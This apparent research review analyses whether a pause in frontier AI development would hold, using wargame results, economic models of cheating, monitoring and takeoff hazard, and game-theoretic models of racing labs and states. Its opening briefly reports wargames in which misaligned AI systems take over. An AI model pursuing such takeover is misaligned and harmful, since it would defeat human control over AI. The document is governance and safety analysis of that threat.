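The games show how a pause might fail, but they are weak evidence about how often it would. Even if the ten games that began with an agreement were independent random trials, two failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They were not independent, since one organisation designed the exercise and used early games to develop AI 2027. Kokotajlo also gave approximate counts from memory.

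The results depend heavily on the person who plays the AI systems, who decides whether they are aligned. If that player chooses misalignment more often, more games will end in takeover, whatever the governments do. Games that began with an agreement may also have gone better partly because both governments were assumed to want one. Two games ended in takeover after a crude pause, but nobody replayed the same situations without the pause, and the AI systems might have taken over anyway.

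### How long a verified pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to study how long two rival countries would have reason to keep to a pause. In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume development. The other country then has a limited time to detect the cheating and restart its own programme.

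If the follower cheats, the window lasts until it catches up with the leader's frozen AI. Suppose the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and copying from the leader closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. The catch-up time is then

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. Gan assumes that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying and 19% from its own research, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

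Gan then lets the follower's research speed up as compute grows, doubling every six months. If the follower starts cheating after a year of the pause, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries' AI systems hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half the time to respond that it had at the start.

A shorter window makes cheating more tempting, so the countries need more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheater whom inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window lasts *w* months, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

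m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Monitoring at a rate of *m* discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so the most monitoring they will accept is 1.5/27 = 0.056 discoveries a month. At that level, voluntary cooperation is sustainable in the model only while the window lasts at least 6.9 months. The window becomes shorter than that after 18.9 months of the pause.

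Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower relies less on copying (41% of its initial progress) | 2.5 |
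| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Unpaused development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The planned pause in these examples lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause is scheduled to end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

Plan A would change several of these assumptions. It lets other countries catch up with the United States, which shortens the response window in Gan's model. It also makes research transparent, which should make monitoring easier. Its long pause in the 2030s lasts about five years, so the transparency would have to help a lot to offset the smaller lead.

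Gan's assumed growth rate for compute, a doubling every six months or fourfold a year, may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and forecasts slower growth as larger data centres take longer to build. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but compute may grow at a different rate from spending.

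Gan also analyses two equally capable rivals, for whom cheating becomes decisive once it achieves as much as the first 12 months of full-speed development. Cooperation then lasts until month 12.4. Slower growth delays the end of cooperation but does not prevent it. As an illustrative calculation, putting growth of 2.2-fold a year into Gan's formula for this case extends cooperation to about month 20.

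A pause could break down before these dates, which are not forecasts of when it would collapse. In the model, both countries racing is also a stable outcome, even while cooperation is sustainable. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start would catch it in time in only 32% of cases, so a government that misjudged its interests and cheated would probably succeed.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the results depend heavily on them. In the simulations that accompany the game, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause has a 2.3% chance. With those risks, neither country would believe the other's threat to resume the race until safety research made a race more survivable. Under these assumptions, cooperation is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader had a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of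 the main calibration's 75%, avoiding a race would be worth less, and cooperation would be sustainable for only about three days.

The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But if the leader restarts after the full 36 months, it still reaches the highest level of capability first.

### When one country holds back alone

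Restraint can raise the risk even if nobody abandons it. In Gan's simulations, a domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk gets too high reduces the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the same rule raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets the follower catch up despite having done less safety research.

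Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader limits capability research to 5% of its compute and devotes 25% to safety, the global risk falls to 41%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with continued safety research, lowers it to 29%. That is almost as low as the 27% for a 12-month pause by both countries, but the leader can't pause alone for longer without losing its lead.

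These figures assume that the danger ends when either country reaches the highest level of capability. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%, compared with 99% for a race. A forecaster who used 7% as the risk of a successful pause would be assuming that the country that finishes first can make the other country's AI safe.

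### The break-even chance of breakdown

A forecaster can combine successful and failed pauses in one formula. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if countries race, *h* the risk if a pause holds, *b* the risk if it breaks down, and *c* the chance of breakdown. The risk with a pause is

(1 − c)h + cb = h + c(b − h)

Setting this equal to *r* gives the break-even probability of breakdown:

c* = (r − h)/(b − h)

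If a pause that holds is safer than racing and a pause that breaks down is more dangerous than racing, pausing lowers the risk when *c* is below c\* and raises it when *c* is above c\*. The table gives examples.

| Risk under racing | Risk if the pause holds | Risk if it breaks down | Break-even chance of breakdown | Overall risk at a 50% chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 85% | 86% | 50% |
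| 75% | 15% | 100% | 71% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 35% |

If racing has a 75% risk of catastrophe, a pause is worth trying even if it is more likely than not to fail. This remains true in the second row, where a breakdown makes catastrophe certain. If racing has a 25% risk, a failed pause can raise the risk by much more.

The AI 2040 team's 50% estimate for breakdown or serious degradation equals the break-even value in the third row. The co-author who cites it also gives about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the deal or force the other countries to act. If the two failures never happened together, the total chance of failure would be 70%. If they were also equally dangerous, the pause would raise the risk in the third row from 25% to 31% but still lower it in the first row from 75% to 64%.

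Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A includes the chance that the deal breaks down, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the 15% in the table. If he accepted the 50% estimate for a breakdown, the risk after one could average at most 30%, even if a deal that held carried no risk. That is well below the 75% used here for racing. The lower figure would make sense if most breakdowns were mild, or if countries really would destroy the new data centres.

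Destructible data centres are meant to lower *b* to *r*. If they succeed completely, a failed pause leaves the risk no higher than a race would have, so the break-even chance is 100%. In the third row, if they work in half of all breakdowns, *b* averages 32.5% and the break-even chance rises from 50% to 67%.

The formula compares a pause with a race. To find whether a pause lowers or raises the risk compared with no response, a forecaster has to replace *r* with the risk under no response. If that risk were 60% in the first row, the break-even chance would fall from 86% to 64%. A pause with a 70% chance of breaking down would then be safer than a race but more dangerous than no response.

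The planned length of a pause affects every term except *r*. A longer pause allows more safety research, which lowers *h*, but it also has more time to break down and lets more compute accumulate. For illustration, if the annual chance of breakdown is constant and the chance over ten years is 50%, the chance over five years is 29%. A five-year pause with a 12% risk if it holds and a 30% risk if it breaks down would then have an overall risk of about 17%. A ten-year pause with the figures in the third row is safer if it holds, at 10%, but its overall risk is 25%, the same as racing.

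## A takeoff model in which slowing down can help or hurt

A slowdown can raise the risk even if nobody cheats and nothing breaks down, because people spend longer alongside dangerous AI systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both this added risk and the benefit of extra time for safety research. Whether a slowdown raises or lowers the risk then depends on other quantities in the model, such as how fast safety researchers learn, rather than on a direction the modeller chose in advance.

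The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures capability on a scale *F*, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Each AI lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, a lab puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety, and the takeoff takes 18 months.

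Halving the share of compute a lab spends on research, from 50% to 25%, delays the end of the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1 months. The delay is small because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, and the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months regardless of that share.

### Danger per month and danger per step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in some condition, so it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from making a transition, and making it faster does not necessarily reduce the risk. Bostrom's example was crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

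Gan uses the same two categories. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the danger, per unit of capability gained, of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Together they give the hazard at any moment:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard, dF/dt is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. In Gan's main calibration, labs add 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, or 1.03 a year, and a year's worth cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling that share makes learning 1.5 times as fast.

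Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75% for a full-speed takeoff, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard *H* of 1.39. Gan splits this hazard equally between state and step hazard. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which labs moving at full speed cross in the last three months.

### What an extra month is worth

When labs slow down, they spend more months at each capability level, which adds state hazard. They also reach each level with more safety knowledge, which reduces both state and step hazard. Speed has no direct effect on total step hazard, because going twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months.

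Gan combines these effects in a quantity called the value of a month:

V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x)

where *x* is the share of compute in capability research, H′(x) is the extra cumulative hazard from a small rise in that share, and τ(x) is the number of months the rise saves. *V* is therefore the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. If *V* is positive, slowing down lowers the risk. If it is negative, slowing down raises it.

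At full speed, the extra knowledge from a month's delay removes about 0.11 of cumulative hazard. Longer exposure adds back a little under 0.03, which leaves *V*, the net reduction, at 0.083 (8.3%) a month. By a rough calculation, the first month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points.

Gan also describes a case in which delay always adds risk. Suppose the state hazard *h* is the same at every capability level, there is no step hazard, and safety knowledge grows at a steady rate σ. The danger on any date then depends on the date alone, and a takeoff of *T* months has a cumulative hazard of

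H = ∫₀ᵀ h e^(−σt) dt = (h/σ)(1 − e^(−σT))

This rises with *T*. One more month adds h e^(−σT), so *V* = −h e^(−σT), which is negative. Slower progress only adds months at the end, without moving any danger to a later date when people know more, so the extra knowledge doesn't help. For example, with *h* at 5% a month and Gan's learning rate, stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 36 raises the probability of catastrophe from 37% to 43%.

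In the opposite case, where the only hazard is step hazard, labs that go slower make every dangerous transition with more knowledge, so delay always lowers the risk as long as safety researchers are learning something. If they learn nothing, slowing down only adds exposure, and in Gan's calibration *V* is negative at every research share.

The overall level of danger doesn't affect whether slowing down helps or hurts, because doubling both *h* and *k* doubles *V* without changing its sign. Two forecasters who put the full-speed risk at 75% and 25% should therefore agree on whether slowing down helps if they agree on the mix of hazards and the rate of learning.

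### Early pauses and late ones

Whether slowing down lowers or raises the risk depends on when labs do it. Gan sets the learning rate so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which judged that a regime based on safety cases could achieve the lower one. The calculation assumes that safety research continues during the pause while compute stops growing, and that development then resumes on its old path.

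The same formula works for a pause at any date. Let *s* be the state hazard per month when the pause begins and *A* the cumulative hazard still ahead. After a pause of *L* months, the hazard from that date onwards is

s/σ + e^(−σL) × (A − s/σ)

instead of *A*. The pause lowers the risk if σA is greater than *s*, and raises it if σA is smaller. Its length affects the size of the change but not the direction.

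The illustrative figures below are calculated by applying the formula to later dates, first with Gan's calibration and then with the same calibration except that safety researchers learn about a sixth as fast, so that the early pause lowers the risk only to 70%. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in both columns.

| Month in which a 12-month pause begins | Risk at Gan's learning rate | Risk at a sixth of that rate |
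|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | 52% | 75% |
| 15 | 67% | 84% |
| 17 | 90% | 96% |

At Gan's learning rate, a pause lowers the risk if it begins before about month 16. With slower learning, it must begin before about month 12. A pause in month 17 does so much harm because it keeps the world at a point where very capable systems are already in use and the state hazard is about 18% a month, and because little hazard is left for the new knowledge to reduce.

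State hazard in the model comes from having a system in use, so a lab that stopped development might avoid much of it by also switching off its newest model. Banning only further training would not have this effect. A late pause would also do less harm if the danger continued after the takeoff. Gan assumes that it ends there, perhaps because an AI that surpasses human experts and is still under control can help to align its successors. In the model, finishing quickly therefore brings safety, which counts against late delays. If the danger went on for years, rushing through the last two months would reduce exposure much less, and knowledge gained during a pause would protect people for longer.

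### Three racing labs and a common rule

Labs may go fast even when *V* is positive and they know it. In Gan's main example, three labs compete for a commercial prize worth Π, and each is worth *B* without it. A lab's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three labs. The second discounts the payoff by *r* = 0.25% for each month the lab takes to arrive. The last contains *p*, the lab's chance of winning the prize, which rises if it arrives before its rivals. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

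A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard to make up for what the lab loses. Gan calls the required amount a hurdle. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle is just *r*, because the delay doesn't affect who wins. For a racing lab it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

where *N* is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, set at one half, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. The first term is *Nr* because a lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so a delay has to remove three times as much before the lab finds it worthwhile. The second term is the fear of losing the prize. Gan didn't estimate κ from market data, but chose the value at which racing labs would put 50% of their compute into research.

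| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

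The common rule is close to a halt. Labs still finish the takeoff because their compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, by which time 0.06% of a lab's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. If compute grew more slowly, labs using the same share would take much longer to finish. Most of the reduction in risk also requires a long delay. A rule that can delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year achieves 28 points of the 69-point reduction.

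Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, a figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for AI takeover by 2100.

| Result | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Value of a month when labs race | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |

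Slowing down still lowers the risk, but there is less risk to remove, and the best common rule is less strict. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a takeoff of about 48 months at the 0.72% share.

Lowering the full-speed risk from 75% to 25% also changes the main reason labs race. At 75%, removing the reward for arriving first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule on its own, but only the last 39% if each lab already has to count all the hazard it creates. The average of the two is 65%. At 25%, the average is 44%, so labs' disregard for the danger they impose on one another matters more than the reward.

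Labs could also reach the common rule's pace without a rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and because each lab's research would advance all of them together, each would take into account the full hazard it added. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real labs publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would have access to the published findings.

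### When one lab slows down alone

A single lab can reduce the risk by holding back, but by much less than a rule that binds all three.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even in the first row, most of the fall from 75% comes from the restrained lab's own work becoming safer. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so their partial slowdown accounts for only 4 points. Their reaction also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is worth less than three times a lab's value without it, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that value, so a small act of restraint has no effect on them.

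A rough calculation on the same scale suggests that each 14-day wait like Anthropic's would lower the risk from 75% by about a third of a percentage point, if one of three labs finished the takeoff 14 days later as a result and the others didn't react. This agrees with Häggström's view that the wait will have almost no effect.

Restraint by one lab never raises the risk in these results, whereas a badly timed domestic rule does in Gan's two-country simulations. But the three-lab model has no foreign competitor, and it assigns each lab a third of the total hazard. If the most careful lab produced less than a third of the hazard, its restraint would lower the risk by less than the table shows.

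### Where the calibration stops fitting

Gan varies the main assumptions in an appendix. In the two rows below that change the share of state hazard, Gan refits the learning rate and the contest so that racing labs still face a 75% risk. The other rows keep the original sensitivity to arriving first.

| Change to the calibration | Risk when labs race | Risk under the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
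| State hazard is a quarter of the total | 75% | 4.6% |
| State hazard is three quarters of the total | 75% | 7.0% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 66% | 3.8% |
| Safety researchers learn 25% more slowly | 89% | 7.4% |
| Safety researchers learn twice as fast | 44% | 3.5% |

Faster learning helps less than it would if labs kept their original speed. Doubling the learning rate would cut the full-speed risk to 32%, but labs respond by raising their research share to 95%, which brings the risk back up to 44%.

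For some inputs, no value of κ makes 50% research a stable choice for racing labs. This happens when:

- the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months;
- the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%;
- the early 12-month pause leaves a risk above about 49%;
- state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total.

Labs can still race despite these failures. With a 9-month takeoff and the original κ, for example, they race at the maximum 95%. A short takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure. At 50% research, exposure offsets 6.4% a month of the benefit of delay with a 9-month takeoff, compared with 2.6% with an 18-month one, while the benefit from extra knowledge hardly changes. At a full-speed risk below 11.8%, a month of delay is worth so little that labs would go faster than 50% even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers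 have produced median estimates of 5% to 10%, below that limit, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

The common rule lowers the risk in every row of the table, but this is weak evidence that slowing down would lower it in reality. Most of the rows assume that a year's early pause removes well over half of the cumulative hazard. That assumption sets the learning rate, which is what makes delay valuable. Even in the row with slower learning, the early pause reduces the risk from 86% to 60%. When Gan halves the learning rate, the search finds no symmetric equilibrium, so the table has no results for more pessimistic assumptions about safety research.

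The case for an early slowdown is nevertheless fairly robust within the model. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, a pause at the very start would raise the risk only if safety researchers learned roughly 50 times more slowly, because the first systems in the takeoff are so much less dangerous than the last. A forecaster who disagreed would need different assumptions about the danger, for example that the first systems are already nearly as dangerous as the last.

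The three-lab game can't be used to compare early and late slowdowns, because each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. It also leaves out customer revenue and the possibility that safety knowledge accumulates faster as total compute grows. If safety researchers could use the extra compute well, delay would probably be worth more than Gan calculates. The 5.8% figure depends on the common rule holding for nearly six years, so a forecaster would have to account for the chance that it breaks down.

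### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The companies agreed to four layers of safety checks:

- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are;
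- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The commitments are voluntary, and the text leaves open whether to turn them into law later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

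The accord does not limit the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

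Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. A voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't work either, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

The audits could still lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would offset part of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The same safety share under a common rule would lower the risk to 4.1%. The accord doesn't require any particular safety share, so 53.6% is a generous estimate of what it could achieve in the model.

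In Gan's model, slowing down can raise or lower the risk, but audits can't raise it. More safety effort lowers the risk in every case Gan reports, even after labs speed up. In practice, a favourable audit could falsely reassure a board or a government about a dangerous system. Gan doesn't model how well the audits work, and the companies don't have to publish the results, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether this is happening.

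The regular meetings might make a later agreement on speed easier, but they may also raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks a common rule on research would have to be kept carefully separate from agreements on prices or output. Making the four layers compulsory would not be enough to slow the race, because labs would still choose their own speed. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so even that step looks unlikely soon.

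## Strategic models of when perceived danger leads to a pause or a race

Published forecasts mostly rely on judgement to assign probabilities to race and restraint. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance without calculating what governments would gain by agreeing to it. Game theory offers a way to derive such probabilities. A modeller writes down what each country or company gets from every outcome and looks for equilibria, which are combinations of choices that no player would want to change alone. If racing is the only equilibrium, a forecast should give a race nearly all the probability. A pause should get more probability as perceived danger rises if that creates an equilibrium in which the players pause. Published models differ on whether it does.

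### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

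The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Information raises the risk because it lets teams work out when they would gain by lowering their safety. Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead by a margin Δ. The second team could win by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader has to lower its safety until the second team no longer gains by undercutting it, at *s* = Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

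In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With µ and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

Perceived danger affects the model through *e*, which measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster. If a disaster comes to seem worse and losing doesn't, *e* falls. In the public case with µ = 2, halving *e* from 1 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, and halving it again cuts it to 12%. Teams therefore become safer as they perceive more danger, and they do so gradually because they can choose any level of safety.

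### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A pausing state puts safety ahead of speed. It can still win, though less often, and its AI is assumed to be safe.

Each state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely and −*C* for a catastrophe. *W* is the winner's advantage, and *C* is the cost a state assigns to losing control of AI. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

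P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth as much as an extra 0.15 of lead.

In this example, two equally capable states have *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, and *C* is either 1 or 4. If both pause, each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, so when *C* = 1 its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1) = 0.57. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

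| Cost of catastrophe and own choice | Payoff if rival pauses | Payoff if rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1, pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| *C* = 1, race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| *C* = 4, pause | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| *C* = 4, race | 0.20 | −0.18 |

When *C* = 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. In the world they call Trust, where *C* = 4, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and diplomacy determines which one occurs.

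The other two worlds are Safe Harmony and Subversion. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so harmful that the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The next table shows which of the four worlds results from different values of *C* and the capability gap, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Frontrunner's lead | Cost of catastrophe | World | Risk of catastrophe |
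|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6 | Preemption | 15% |
| None | 1.6 to 8.9 | Trust | 0% or 15% |
| None | Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | 0% |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Preemption | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Subversion | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | Above 3.6 | Safe Harmony | 0% |

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, since it can give up some speed and still be ahead. It makes the laggard less willing, since it would probably lose an honest contest. The other inputs also affect when states pause. For equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because it leaves neither state confident that a sprint would succeed.

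*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, expresses a similar threshold as a probability. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable when the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes doom exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, also finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

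### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Two states are competing to deploy AGI. The AI is worth *V* to the state that deploys it first and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost *I*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

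leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever *V* is above I/π, but leading has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. A larger *D* widens the region.

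Suppose π is 80%, *V* is 10 and *I* is 1. If *D* is 10, the leader expects 5 and the follower −2. If *D* is 100, the leader expects −13 and the follower −20. Leading is better than following by 7 in both cases. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which in the second case is far better than either.

Fear can even speed up the race. If a state believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to lower the risk for everyone, and the incentive to do so grows with *D*. In the example with *D* at 100, a state that rates its rival's AI as only 70% safe gains 17 from leading, rather than 7. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival was more careful would become more willing to wait as *D* rose, but few leaders seem likely to think that.

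Tan therefore predicts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by sharing the winner's gains or by making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system. This is compatible with Garekar's view that cooperation will require major incidents, but it adds a condition. A forecaster who expects an incident to produce a pause should be able to say which payoff it would change.

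### The assumption behind the disagreement

In Tan's model, the follower waits while the leader deploys AI that is just as dangerous as the follower's would have been. Waiting cannot prevent a catastrophe because the comparison includes no outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan contrasts this model with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and each state takes its rival's acceleration as given.

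The disagreement is therefore about whether one state's restraint can change the probability of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues' formulas can produce either answer. A state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has an 18% chance of winning with safe AI. Its pause lowers the risk from 15% to 12.3%, so pausing alone is worthwhile if *C* is above 8.9. If its chance of winning were 1%, *C* would have to be above about 277. If it had no chance, the risk would be 15% whatever it did, and *C* would cancel out, as *D* does in Tan's model.

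The cancellation also disappears from Tan's model if a state expects its rival to wait whenever it does. The state would then compare the payoff from leading with a payoff of 0, and with *D* at 100 it would wait.

The important question for a forecaster is how leaders think their rivals would respond to restraint. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks of a race better than the years before them. This suggests that forecasters should give a pause a lower probability as the race nears its end, unless verification or a treaty has made each side's restraint depend on the other's. Growing alarm may not offset this decline.

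### Companies that would stop if their rivals did

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and analyses when two companies with this preference would stop.

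In a model of two competing companies, each keeps advancing until it stops for good. Further progress raises a company's profits but exposes both companies to a hazard that would permanently end all profits. The hazard comes only from development, so it disappears once both have stopped. Once one company has stopped, the other stops when the hazard exceeds the proportional growth in profit from continuing. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where this condition holds for equally advanced companies. A higher hazard makes that point come earlier.

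Slow monitoring can undo this result. In the main example, with time measured in years, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both companies stop. Doubling the hazard raises the limit to 35 years, so greater danger allows cooperation with slower monitoring.

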